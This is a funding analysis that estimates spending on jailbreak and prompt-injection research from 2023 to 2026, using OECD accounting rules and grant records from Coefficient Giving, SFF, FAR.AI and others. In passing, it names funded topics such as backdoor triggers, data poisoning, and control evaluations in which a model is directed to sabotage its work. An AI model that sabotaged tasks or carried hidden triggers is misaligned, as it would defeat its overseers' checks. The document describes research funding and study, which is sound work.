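# How much was spent on language model attack research, 2023 to 2026

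## What counts as attack research and what counts as spending

Attack research is work that finds, measures or explains ways to make a large language model break its developer's rules. A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to these models and set rules for them. For example, a model should refuse to help someone build a weapon and should keep a customer's files private. University groups, non-profit organisations, government institutes, specialist companies and the developers themselves do attack research. Foundations, governments, investors and the developers fund it.

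No organisation publishes a total for spending on language model attack research. Some of the money appears in grant databases, some in government budgets, and some only in company accounts that do not itemise it. Any estimate depends on which work counts as attack research and which sums count as spending, and either choice can change it severalfold.

### The terms

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. The attacker is usually the user. In a prompt injection, an attacker other than the user plants instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows them.

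Red-teaming means testing a system by having people or programs attack it on purpose. It is also used for many things besides attack research, which is much of the reason spending on attack research is hard to count. Safeguards are a developer's defences against misuse: training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring, and acting against the accounts of people who break the terms of use.

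### Where research stops

The narrow count includes only spending on attack research. The wide count adds spending on defences against attacks, red-teaming for dangerous capabilities (such as helping with a bioweapon or breaking into a network), and commercial testing. Commercial testing means checking a product for its release or for a customer, whether the developer's own staff or a hired firm does the work.

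Government statisticians have a similar problem when they measure research and development (R&D), and for more than half a century they have worked from a handbook published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Its 2015 edition, the *Frascati Manual 2015*, defines R&D as creative and systematic work that adds to the stock of knowledge or devises new applications for it. To count as R&D, an activity must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic (planned, budgeted and recorded) and transferable, so that others could reproduce the result.

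The OECD excludes routine testing from R&D, "even if undertaken by R&D personnel". In one of its examples, blood tests for ordinary check-ups are not R&D, but a special programme of blood tests on patients taking a new drug is. For software, new and original security techniques count as R&D, while standard methods of security verification do not. This distinction applies fairly easily to language models. Inventing a way to jailbreak a model is research, but running a list of known jailbreaks against it is routine testing. New methods for routine jobs also count as R&D, so writing the first program that generates jailbreaks automatically is research, but running that program regularly is not.

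Work that developers do not publish can still count as research, because the OECD expects businesses to protect their results and asks only that they record them. Work that only imitates or reverse-engineers what others already know does not count, because it is not novel. An attempt to reproduce a published result can count if it finds a discrepancy.

If a developer pays a team to collect ten thousand new jailbreaks and then trains a filter to block them, the project has to be split, as the OECD does with mixed items such as industrial design. Finding the jailbreaks belongs in the narrow count. Training the filter belongs only in the wide count because it is research into defence, even though it may well pass all five of the OECD's tests. Once the filter is in service, running it on every message is an ordinary operating cost and belongs in neither count. The OECD likewise stops counting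 work on a prototype as R&D once testing and the necessary changes are complete.

A test of hacking ability measures whether a model can break into a practice network. The target is the network rather than the model, and the model need not break any of its developer's rules to do what the tester asks, so the test belongs only in the wide count. But a released model may refuse to hack, and the testers then have to jailbreak it before they can measure anything. The time they spend on the jailbreak is attack research if they had to find a new one.

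The routine pre-release test is the hardest to classify. Before each launch, a developer runs a fixed set of known attacks and checks that the new model resists them. Under the rule on routine tests, this is not research, and it goes in the wide count as commercial testing. However, drug trials before approval also test a product on its way to market, and by convention the OECD allows statisticians to treat the first three phases as R&D. One could argue that a new model is more like a new drug than a patient's blood sample, since nobody knows how it will behave.

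Some pre-release testing belongs in the narrow count. When a developer gives experts several weeks to break a new model by any means they can think of, the outcome is uncertain and the attacks may be new. Running a fixed list of known attacks falls outside the count because it shows only whether the model resists them. If the list exposes an unknown weakness and a team then studies it, the study counts, much as the OECD counts "feedback" R&D on problems that appear after a product goes into production.

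### Whose books to use

The OECD's other useful rule is to count money where the research is done. Its main national indicator covers all spending on R&D performed in an economy in a given period. Eurostat (2026), the European Union's statistical office, likewise counts spending in the unit that does the R&D, "whatever the source of funds". If a foundation gives a university $1m and the university spends it on research, the $1m is counted once, at the university, even if it passed through two other organisations on the way.

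A second way to measure spending is to ask the funders. Eurostat (2022) describes both methods and sets two conditions for calling a payment R&D funding: resources must pass directly from one body to another, and the transfer must be intended and used for R&D. A funder knows what it intended, but use is harder to confirm because often only the recipient knows what the money bought.

The OECD generally recommends counting research spending where the work is performed. For government budgets, it also allows counting from the funder's side, because budgets come out sooner and show what policy the money served. This can count the same money more than once, since ministries pay agencies, agencies pay institutes and institutes subcontract, and each may report it. To avoid this, the OECD uses net budgets. A government institute with a budget of 10 million, of which 3 million is contract research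 for outside clients, counts for 7 million, because the clients' budgets already include the other 3 million.

Spending on attack research would ideally also be counted from the records of the organizations that perform it, but those records are mostly not public. Universities and developers do not normally report jailbreak spending as a separate line. A count therefore has to start largely from funders' records and subtract transfers, which is the weaker of the OECD's two methods.

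### Kinds of money

A pledge is a public statement that somebody intends to spend a sum, and it may name no recipient. A commitment is money promised, often for several years, whether or not the funder has paid it. A disbursement is money actually paid out in a given period. For example, a foundation might announce a $20m programme in 2024, sign grants worth $12m in 2025 and pay $5m of that by December. A newspaper could correctly report any of these figures, but they describe the same money at different stages, so adding them to get $37m would count some of it more than once.

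Government budgets go through even more stages. The OECD separates seven, from early forecasts, through the sums a legislature votes, to obligations (money committed during the year) and finally expenditure. Voted money can go unspent. The OECD does not require every country to report the same stage, but it asks each to be consistent. For attack research, disbursements come closest to actual spending. Where only commitments are on record, they have to be used instead, spread over the years they cover. A pledge should not be counted until it becomes a commitment.

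An investor in a red-teaming start-up exchanges cash for shares, and any research spending happens later, when the start-up pays its researchers. The OECD similarly leaves equity investments out of government R&D budgets because the government receives a financial asset in return. A company's revenue is what its customers pay it, and its cost is what it spends on salaries, computing and everything else.

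The figure to use for a company is the part of its costs spent on research. If a start-up raises $10m, earns $4m from customers and spends $9m in one year, adding the three gives $23m, but the company spent only $9m, some of it on sales staff and rent. Firms of this kind rarely publish their research costs. Revenue is a better substitute than investment because customers at least paid for work, though it includes any profit. For the same reason, the OECD warns that budget figures, which include the full price of an R&D contract, will differ from figures reported by the organisations that do the research, which should exclude profit.

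The last type is help in kind, such as a developer giving researchers free use of its models or a cloud company giving them free compute, meaning time on its processors. No cash changes hands, and the researchers' accounts may not record the help. The OECD leaves most indirect government support out of the budget figures because there is no proven way to value it. But when a government facility serves outside researchers at a reduced price, the OECD values the subsidy at the economic cost of the service minus what the researchers paid. The second method suits free compute better if the cost is known. Usually the only public number is the list price, which tends to overstate the giver's cost, so free compute belongs on a separate line from cash.

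### The counting rule

With these distinctions in place, one formula covers every kind of record:

Total = sum of (amount × attribution share × time share) − transfers already counted

The attribution share is the fraction of a grant, budget or company's costs that goes to attack research. It may be close to one for a project with a clear title, but it is much harder to set for general support, which is a grant to a whole organisation rather than a specific project. The OECD similarly has statisticians set coefficients for the R&D portion of budget lines that mix R&D with other work, and asks them to publish the coefficients so that users can check them. The time share is the fraction of a multi-year sum that falls within 2023 to 2026. Without a payment schedule, the simplest assumption is that the recipient spends the money evenly.

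As a hypothetical example, a foundation grants $3m to a research institute for the three years 2025 to 2027. The institute keeps $2m and regrants $1m to a university laboratory, which spends all of it on jailbreak research over the same three years. The institute spends a quarter of its $2m on attack research, half on filters and the rest on unrelated work. So $1.5m of the $3m goes to attack research, an attribution share of one half. Two of the three years fall within the report's period. Two databases list the $3m grant, and one of them also lists the regrant as a separate entry.

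| Entry | Amount | Attribution share | Time share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant, first database | $3m | 1/2 | 2/3 | $1.00m |
| Same grant, second database | $3m | 1/2 | 2/3 | $1.00m |
| Regrant, second database | $1m | 1 | 2/3 | $0.67m |
| All entries | $7m | | | $2.67m |
| Minus the repeated grant | | | | −$1.00m |
| Minus the regrant | | | | −$0.67m |
| Narrow count | | | | $1.00m |

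The narrow count is $1m, and the wide count, which includes the institute's work on filters, is about $1.67m. Simply adding up the databases would give $7m.

Each deduction for repeated money has to be multiplied by the same share as the entry it cancels. Subtracting the full $4m of repeated money after the other entries have been multiplied by their shares would make the total negative. Deleting the duplicates before multiplying gives the same result and is usually easier.

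The accuracy of the count depends on the estimated shares. If the public record describes the grant only as support for AI safety, a compiler may be able to say only that between a quarter and three quarters of it went to attack research. The narrow count then runs from $0.5m to $1.5m. The count also depends on timing. If the laboratory does not start spending until 2027, its $1m drops out and the count falls to $0.33m. The OECD assigns multi-year projects to the year in which they are budgeted. Under that convention, if the foundation were a government that had budgeted everything in 2025, all $3m would fall inside the period and the narrow count would be $1.5m. The convention suits budget statistics, but spreading the money over the duration of the work gives a more accurate estimate of how much was spent by a certain date.

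### The period and its gaps

This report covers the four calendar years from 2023 to 2026. The period starts just after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which brought a language model to a mass audience. Grants that run partly outside the period count in proportion to the time inside it, so a three-year grant that began in January 2022 contributes two thirds of its value.

The data for 2026 are incomplete. As of early October, nearly a quarter of the year remains, and funders often publish grants well after awarding them, so records are thin even for the months already past. Official statistics are slower. Eurostat aims to release preliminary R&D figures 11 months after the end of a year and final figures after 20. On that schedule, final figures for 2024 were due in August 2026, preliminary figures for 2025 are due in November 2026, and final figures for 2026 are due in August 2028.

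A drop in recorded funding for 2026 is therefore weak evidence that funders lost interest. The OECD accepts preliminary estimates that extend the last known figure using the growth rate of a large component, as long as users expect revisions. This method is safer for a national research budget than for a small field, where one large grant can make funding rise sharply one year and fall sharply the next.

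## Published surveys of AI safety funding

The closest published figures to a total for attack research are totals for AI safety, the wider field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. That field also includes work on how models function internally, on training them to behave well, on policy and on recruiting researchers. At least four surveys since 2023 have estimated the field's funding, with figures ranging from about $80m for one year to $2.8bn for two decades. Only one survey has a category for red-teaming, and that category contains no grant money.

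Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder in the field. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The surveys differ partly because there are several defensible ways to count Coefficient Giving's funding.

### How the four surveys count

The earliest survey is one author's 2023 overview for people looking for grants, updated in January 2025. The author added up the AI safety grants in the main funds' databases by year, including work on severe risks from advanced AI but not work on bias, jobs or disinformation. The estimates for 2023 are about $46m from Open Philanthropy, about $30m from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and about $4.3m from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes smaller grants. The total is roughly $80m. The SFF mostly gives away the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder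 of Skype. Open Philanthropy also gave money to the Long-Term Future Fund, so the author subtracted those regrants before charting the totals. The overview has no category for attack research. The nearest entry is a $10m industry fund for new red-teaming and evaluation techniques.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform where donors fund public project proposals, is also organised by funder. Its 1 November edition lists thirteen funders, with estimates of what most gave in 2025 and what each expects to give in 2026. It has no grand total, but the 2025 column adds up to about $566m, of which Coefficient Giving accounts for $409m. Manifund warns that many entries are best guesses from public information and that some money appears in two rows. For instance, Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes grants and has its own row.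 The table has no column for research area. A note on a $5m fund from Mercor, a company with a platform for hiring experts, mentions red-teaming methods, but Manifund left that fund out of the table.

The other two surveys start from individual grants. One is a dataset on the history of AI safety that a single compiler published in July 2026. It lists 323 dated events from 2005 to June 2026. Most are events such as the founding of an organisation, a paper or a new law, but 79 are itemised grants, worth $763.6m in total. The compiler tagged each event with a year, an actor (for a grant, the funder) and a research direction.

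The dataset uses "grant" loosely. Its $144m for the SFF is the sum of six annual totals, and its government programmes, which make up about $339m, or 44% of the total, include some announced budgets. The compiler counted Canada's C$50m over five years and Australia's A$29.9m over four years in full, but under the counting rule set out earlier, only the part that falls between 2023 and 2026 should count. The dataset assigns $335m to 2024 and later and $242m to 2022 and 2023 together, so its total since the start of 2023 is between $335m and $577m.

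Manifund's second survey, Trace, is a much larger database. *Announcing Trace* reports that it tracks $2.8bn of AI safety funding going back to 2003, in over 4,500 grants from over 700 funders. Software collects most of the records from sources such as funders' own lists and US tax filings. Where a funder does not report its grants, Manifund enters an estimate. For one such funder, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Trace records a total of $47m but itemises only 9% of it.

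Trace lets users split the money by cause area, such as AI safety or animal welfare, but attack research is a narrower category. Manifund (2026) cautions that AI assigned most of the cause-area tags and that they may be inaccurate. The tags also affect the headline figure, because Trace includes animal welfare grants that came in with the records of Coefficient Giving and another funder.

Two surveys can disagree even when both rely on the same fund's announcements. For 2024, the history dataset puts SFF grants at $24.0m, while Manifund, using a chart on the fund's homepage, puts them at $41m. For 2023, the dataset has the higher figure, $42.3m against $33m. The two-year totals are closer, at $66m in the dataset and $74m in Manifund's survey, so part of the disagreement probably comes from assigning the same grants to different years. For 2025, both have about $35m.

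### Why red-teaming has papers but no grants

The compiler of the history dataset also counted research papers by searching a public archive for phrases typical of each research direction. The search found papers on red-teaming, but the dataset contains no itemised grant for it. Taken literally, this would mean nobody funded red-teaming research.

The search finds a paper if its title or abstract contains the right words, no matter who paid for the work, and a paper can appear under several directions, while each grant has only one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gave out $9.2m through its AI Safety Fund, which the compiler placed under evaluations, meaning tests of what models can do and how they behave. But the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* includes a project by the company Faculty AI on automated red-teaming for biosecurity risks. The dataset records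 recipients only as free text, so readers cannot easily re-sort the money by project.

Small grants are also easy to miss in a list of 79 entries. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* page, for instance, lists $100,000 for an AI red-teaming bootcamp at the University of California, Berkeley. Regrants can be hard to identify too. Open Philanthropy gave $12m to an intermediary that passed money on to university groups, including one grant for an automated red-teaming system, which a reader could not tell from the title of the original grant. Papers by a developer's own staff need no grant, so a list of grants would not capture their cost.

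The dataset's figure for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, shows how much its totals depend on which grants it covers. The compiler found only $1.04m in itemised grants for interpretability and concluded that it received about 37 times as much scientific attention as the funding would predict. However, the 2023 overview lists a single Open Philanthropy grant of $2.6m for interpretability research, made in November 2023, which is more than twice the dataset's total. The dataset's zero for red-teaming is therefore weak evidence that funders gave nothing to it.

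The compiler also kept about $268m of venture investment in five start-ups, most of them AI security firms, separate from the grants, explaining that investors expect a return and donors do not. A count of research spending has to leave investment out too. But the $763.6m figure alone omits the commercial side of the field, where much of the testing of models for paying customers happens.

### One funder, two years, six totals

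The figures below all describe Coefficient Giving.

| Year | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $28m | Technical AI safety grants in the public database, probably for part of the year |
| 2024 | about $50m | Commitments to technical AI safety research projects |
| 2024 | $168m | Commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| 2025 | $324.3m | All grants that the public database lists for its main AI fund |
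| 2025 | $351m | Commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| 2025 | $409m | The $324.3m plus $85.0m from a second fund |

The $28m comes from *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024), which counts the grants labelled "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" in Open Philanthropy's grant list, excluding those for policy. The count probably stopped before the end of the year. Without evaluations, it comes to about $9m, while the analysis projects $10.8m for the whole of 2024. That would fit a count covering about ten months.

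The $50m is the chief executive's own figure. Outsiders would find less partly because, as Berger (2025) also noted in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, the public database generally leaves out grants that the organisation advises for donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz. Those donors supplied about 15% of the money the organisation raised or directed in 2024. Scaling the $28m to twelve months gives about $34m, and allowing for the other donors brings it to about $40m. Late entries in the database or a broader definition of technical research may explain the remaining $10m.

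The $168m comes from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It also includes security and fieldbuilding (training programmes, events and other ways of bringing people into the field). In 2024 a separate team at Open Philanthropy made many of the training and mentoring grants, and the filter behind the $28m probably missed them. These grants matter here because they can fund attack research, such as a trainee spending three months finding jailbreaks.

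For 2025, Manifund added up the grants in Coefficient Giving's public database. Its total of $409m includes 189 grants worth $324.3m from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and 43 grants from the GCR Opportunities Fund. The second fund supports work on global catastrophic risks in general, so some of its grants may have little to do with AI. Coefficient Giving itself reported $351m for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. This is more than the database lists for the entire AI fund, so either the database is missing grants, some of the $351m came from other funds, or both.

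The database total also changes after the year has ended. According to Manifund, the second fund's figure for 2025 fell from $97.0m to $85.0m in the two weeks to 1 October 2026, apparently because Coefficient Giving re-dates or reclassifies grants as well as adding them. The same sum done in mid-September would have come to about $421m.

The largest 2024 total is six times the smallest, while the largest 2025 total is only about a quarter above the smallest. The 2025 figures look more consistent because all three are broad totals that don't separate out technical research. If technical projects had kept their 2024 share of about 30% ($50m of $168m), they would have received about $105m in 2025, but that share may well have changed as the total doubled.

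### What the 2024 grants paid for

Only one of the six totals, the $28m, is broken down by research area. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* assigns 68% of it, or about $19m, to evaluations and benchmarking. Most of these grants came from one call for proposals on language model benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. The author usually sorted grants by title alone and acknowledged errors.

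The remaining 32%, about $9m, went to interpretability, robustness, value alignment, forecasting, fieldbuilding and other approaches. Robustness research, the study of whether models keep behaving as intended under attack or in unusual conditions, is the area closest to attack research. The text gives no separate figure for robustness, but it must have received less than $9m, because that amount also covered at least five other areas. Attack research could still have received more than $9m, because some grants filed under evaluations could include the search for new attacks.

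In figures for the full year, the chief executive, Berger, reported roughly $25m of spending on benchmarks for language model agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. That is about half of the $50m, not two thirds. Some of these benchmarks help to measure whether models can assist with cyberattacks or the creation of pandemics, so they are tests of dangerous capabilities and belong in the wide count but not the narrow one. If none of the benchmark money paid for attack research, at most about $25m of the technical research commitments for 2024 could belong in the narrow count.

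Berger did not break down the other $25m, but he mentioned grantees who were stress-testing whether current safety techniques deal with known risks, and much of that work would count as attack research. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical safety research listed adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on models and defences against them, first among its five groups of research topics. Berger wrote that the organisation aimed to allocate at least $40m through the call. An even split of $40m would have given adversarial machine learning $8m, part of it for defences, but funders seldom split money evenly.

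### Growth since 2023

Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants fell before rising. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* reports grants, excluding those for evaluations, of $62.1m in 2022, $43.4m in 2023 and a projected $10.8m in 2024. Berger later wrote that Open Philanthropy had spent too slowly on technical safety in 2024. He attributed this to difficulty hiring senior staff and disappointment with the results of earlier grants.

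Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments then grew from $168m in 2024 to $351m in 2025, and in September 2026 it expected to pass $1bn for the year, about six times the 2024 figure. It committed $352m in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that the organisation directed over $1bn in 2025 across all its causes, which include global health and farm animal welfare. AI safety alone may therefore receive as much in 2026 as all causes did in 2025.

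Coefficient Giving has not reported a 2023 figure on the same basis as the $1bn. That total is more than twenty times the $46m in the 2023 overview, but part of the difference comes from using a wider definition and counting grants that the public database leaves out. The SFF's figures are more consistent from year to year. Manifund reports that the SFF homepage lists $33m in 2023, $41m in 2024, $35m in 2025 and $64m in 2026, so its giving nearly doubled in three years.

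The total for all thirteen funders in Manifund's table rises from about $566m in 2025 to about $1.85bn in 2026. The 2026 figure is much less certain. It includes $250m from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, although the foundation had published no list of its AI safety grants by 1 November. It also includes $200m from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, based on a target in hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. The $100m for Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, is the most it planned to give across all its focus areas, including animal welfare.

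Spending will rise more slowly than commitments because some of the largest new grants run for two or three years. Only a ninth of a three-year grant that starts in September 2026 falls before the end of that year. Attack research may also not get a constant share of the growth. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160m, supports a new organisation for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as their designers intend.

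### Which totals can serve as ceilings

A total is a valid upper limit on attack research spending only if it includes all funding of the kind in question. Unrelated work and double counting make the limit less precise but don't invalidate it.

The history dataset's $763.6m can't serve as a ceiling for recorded grants. It has 79 grants from all funders over two decades, while Coefficient Giving's public database lists 232 from just two of its funds in 2025. Trace's $2.8bn is a better ceiling for recorded grants up to the end of 2025, though a very loose one. It is less reliable for 2026 because it uses grant lists that lag behind funding decisions. On 1 November, the database listed about $287m for 2026 from Coefficient Giving's two funds, less than the organisation had committed in August alone.

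The best upper limits on Coefficient Giving's own grants for attack research are $168m for 2024 and $351m for 2025, because attack research could be counted under technical work, security or training. The $50m figure for 2024 is a tighter limit, but it covers only technical research projects. The $28m and $324.3m figures can't safely be used as upper limits, because both come from an incomplete database and may be too low.

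Manifund's total of $566m is close to all philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2025. Manifund has no 2025 figure for Astralis, a pooled fund that gave out more than $30m in its first 18 months. It also leaves out about $7m from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds work on AI risk, and about $5m from the Frontier Model Forum's fund. Adding all three gives roughly $610m, a reasonable working ceiling for philanthropic spending on attack research that year. The true amount is likely far smaller, because the $610m also covers policy work, training and every other kind of safety research.

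None of the four surveys gives an upper limit for spending on attack research from all sources. Manifund's table leaves out government institutes, and the history dataset and Trace cover them only in part. Only the 2023 overview includes developers' spending on their own staff, and it gives a rough estimate for the safety teams of four companies.

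## Grants from philanthropic funders

The surveys add up everything that funders give to AI safety, so their totals are upper limits. A count of individual grants includes only the money that went to attacks on language models, but very few grants are described that way. Most of the philanthropic money that reached attack research probably went through organisations with several lines of work, such as FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute in Berkeley, California. The count therefore depends mainly on the share of those organisations' work attributed to attacks.

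### Grants with a stated purpose

Three small grants look closest to attack research. Open Philanthropy gave Purdue University $170,000 for Professor Xiangyu Zhang's research on making language models more robust against adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. It also gave $45,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit that supports university researchers, for Stephen Casper's project on latent adversarial training. The third is the $100,000 grant for the red-teaming bootcamp at the University of California, Berkeley.

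Both grants go in the wide count and not the narrow one, because they fund defences. The Purdue research aims to strengthen models. Casper's project is on latent adversarial training, in which researchers search a model's internal activity for states that set off bad behaviour and train the model to behave well in those states. Open Philanthropy (2025) wrote in its guide to the research it wanted to fund that an advantage of such methods is that researchers never have to find an input that jailbreaks the model.

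The bootcamp belongs in neither count because it was designed for teaching and was too short for beginners to produce much research. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Red-teaming Bootcamp* describes a one-week course, planned for summer 2025, to teach postdocs and early-career professionals from fields other than machine learning how AI systems work, how they fail, and how to detect the failures.

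Other grants funded adversarial robustness research without mentioning language models. Good Ventures' *University of California Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research (2023)* records $114,000 for two graduate students in Professor Cihang Xie's laboratory. Longterm Wiki's *Carnegie Mellon University — Research on Adversarial Examples* records $343,235 over three years for Professor Aditi Raghunathan's work on adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to make machine learning models err. Longterm Wiki is a website that copies entries from funders' grant lists. Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* records $320,000 over three years for Robin Jia's early-career research, which also covers how well models handle unfamiliar data.

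Open Philanthropy made the last two grants, to Carnegie Mellon and the University of Southern California, before 2023, so a search for grants awarded from 2023 onwards would miss them. But the universities probably spent much of the money during the period. Carnegie Mellon's three-year grant began in July 2022, so 30 of its 36 months fall within the period, or about $286,000. The University of Southern California's grant began in August 2021, so 19 months fall within the period, or about $169,000.

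| Recipient | Amount | Awarded | Purpose | Part in 2023–2026 | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue | $170,000 | Not stated | Making language models robust | $170,000 | Wide |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $45,000 | Not stated | Latent adversarial training | $45,000 | Wide |
| UC Berkeley | $100,000 | January 2025 | Red-teaming course | $100,000 | Neither |
| UC Santa Cruz | $114,000 | January 2023 | Adversarial robustness | $114,000 | Unclear |
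| Carnegie Mellon | $343,235 | July 2022 | Adversarial examples | $286,000 | Unclear |
| Southern California | $320,000 | August 2021 | Adversarial robustness | $169,000 | Unclear |

The table counts the Purdue and Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative grants as falling entirely within the period, although their descriptions give no date. The three unclear grants total $569,000. None of this counts if all the work was on other kinds of AI, such as image recognition. If it was all on language models and the researchers spent half their time devising attacks, $284,000 belongs in the narrow count. Together, the six grants therefore add between nothing and about $0.3m to the narrow count, and between $0.2m and $0.8m to the wide count.

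### The 2025 call for proposals

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) was the largest known philanthropic call through which researchers could apply for money for attack research. It lists 21 research areas in five groups, and Open Philanthropy expected to spend roughly $40m on them over five months. One area, "jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment", covers new techniques for finding inputs that make models pursue goals their developers tried to rule out.

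Open Philanthropy's call for proposals describes its plans for the money but doesn't list the grants awarded. Its grants database doesn't identify them either, because entries such as Purdue's name a broad focus area and not the call that led to the grant. An equal split of the $40m among the call's 21 research areas would put $1.9m into jailbreaks, which is an unreliable estimate of actual spending.

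Open Philanthropy starred eight of the 21 areas, including jailbreaks, as favourites and set a high bar for three others. If a starred area received twice as much as an ordinary one, and an area with a high bar received half as much, the total weight would be 8 × 2 + 10 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 27.5. Jailbreaks would then get 2/27.5 of the $40m, or $2.9m. The whole adversarial group, with four starred areas and one ordinary area, would get $13.1m, compared with $9.5m if the money were divided equally among the 21 areas.

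The wide range of grant sizes also makes any average unreliable. Open Philanthropy offered grants of $50,000 to $5m, for purposes ranging from fees for using a developer's model to the launch of a new research organisation. One $5m grant would use an eighth of the $40m, more than two and a half times the average per area. Open Philanthropy also said that it could spend substantially more if it received enough good applications, and that it would fund some work outside the 21 areas.

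More important for this count, the jailbreak area differs from jailbreak research in general. In its guide, Open Philanthropy asked for "competent" violations, in which a model takes purposeful steps toward a forbidden goal, and excluded cases in which the model merely gets confused. It preferred inputs that trigger bad behaviour by accident to inputs written to cause harm, which the guide describes as a focus on safety over security. It was also more interested in rules that developers train into a model than in rules in the prompt, which researchers on prompt injection usually study. A typical project that tricks a chatbot into answering a forbidden question would have met few of these preferences.

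Other areas also leave room for attack research. Open Philanthropy invited proposals for both attack and defence on backdoors, where researchers plant hidden triggers in a model and test whether safety training removes them. In control evaluations, a red team directs a model to sabotage its work and a blue team tries to catch the sabotage. Work on unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model, has to include a red team that tries to recover that knowledge. Even the area on practical uses of interpretability mentions finding adversarial inputs.

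The published plan supports estimates from about $0.95m to $5.8m, so a range is more useful than the average. The low estimate counts half of the $1.9m equal share, because the area gives priority to accidental failures. The high estimate counts all of the $2.9m weighted share for jailbreaks and half of the weighted shares for backdoors and control evaluations, because both pair attackers with defenders.

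Some of the spending may fall after 2026, which lowers the bottom of the range further. Projects were to last six months to two years, and Open Philanthropy aimed to decide on full proposals within about two months. It closed applications in April 2025 but, according to the later version of the call, kept the form open until 15 July for resubmissions and a few late entries. A two-year project that began in August 2025 would have 17 of its 24 months inside the period, which reduces the low figure to about $0.7m. For the wide count, the equal and weighted shares of the whole adversarial group give between $6.7m and $13.1m, with the same adjustment for time at the low end.

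### General support: FAR.AI and Palisade

FAR.AI's largest grant is $28,675,000 over three years from September 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*. That is nearly three quarters the size of the entire call. If FAR.AI spends the money evenly, it will spend $12.7m in the 16 months before 2027.

According to its entry, the grant pays for a larger technical research team, an internship and fellowship programme, a governance team and related costs. It is therefore not strictly general support, but it covers so much of the organisation that it raises the same problem. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes FAR.AI's plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, support over 20 fellows annually, and hold three large workshops a year instead of two. FAR.AI's research topics include robustness, deception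 and formal safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). It also reports past work on interpretability and red-teaming.

The technical team might use between half and four fifths of the money, with the rest going to governance and other programmes, and might spend between a tenth and half of its time finding new attacks on language models. Multiplying the two low figures and the two high figures gives an attribution share of 5% to 40%, so the narrow count is between $0.6m and $5.1m. Both ends are plausible, since some robustness research concerns systems other than language models and a lot of it develops defences, but a team known for red-teaming could spend half its time on attacks.

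Including defences widens the range. If 30% to 80% of the technical work involves attacks or defences against them, then 15% to 64% of the grant money, or $1.9m to $8.2m, falls under the wide count.

Longterm Wiki's *Palisade Research — General Support (2025)* records two general support grants, totalling $2,123,463, to Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies what AI systems could do in the wrong hands. According to the entry, Palisade studies how advances in hacking, deception and persuasion affect the risk of catastrophe. Most of that work measures dangerous capabilities, so only the time its staff spend finding new ways past a model's refusals belongs in the narrow count.

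A low share of 5% and a high share of 40% are defensible for Palisade too. The entry gives no duration, but if the money lasts two years from May 2025, 20 of the 24 months fall inside the period and $1.77m of the total counts. The narrow count would then be between $0.09m and $0.71m. The wide count, using shares of 50% to 90%, would be between $0.9m and $1.6m. The 90% share assumes that a tenth of the money goes to work other than research, such as explaining findings to the public.

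A breakdown of staff time by project would remove most of the uncertainty in the range for FAR.AI. For Palisade, the breakdown would also have to separate time spent getting round a model's refusals from time spent on the test that follows, and researchers may not record those hours separately.

### Money that passes through FAR.AI

FAR.AI also gives grants, which creates a real case of the double counting in the earlier hypothetical example. Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting* records $12m from Open Philanthropy in June 2024 to support FAR.AI's own grantmaking in technical AI safety. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* names four projects that the money supports:

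- Wenbo Guo, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, is building automated systems that generate adversarial prompts and test models against threats during and after training.
- Ashwinee Panda, at the University of Maryland, is working on ways to protect models from jailbreaks and from attacks that retrain them.
- Florian Tramèr, at ETH Zurich, is studying data poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data), consistency checks, the theft of models and prompt injection.
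- Nicholas Tomlin, at UC Berkeley, is studying how to explain the decisions of AI systems that outperform people, for example at chess.

The same money can be counted three times, in Open Philanthropy's entry for FAR.AI, in FAR.AI's grant to a university, and in the university's research accounts. If FAR.AI had passed on all $12m, adding the three figures would give $36m.

FAR.AI gives no amounts for the four projects, so a compiler cannot subtract the regrants. The practical solution is to keep the $12m entry, leave out every grant that FAR.AI made from it, and use the project descriptions only to estimate the attribution share.

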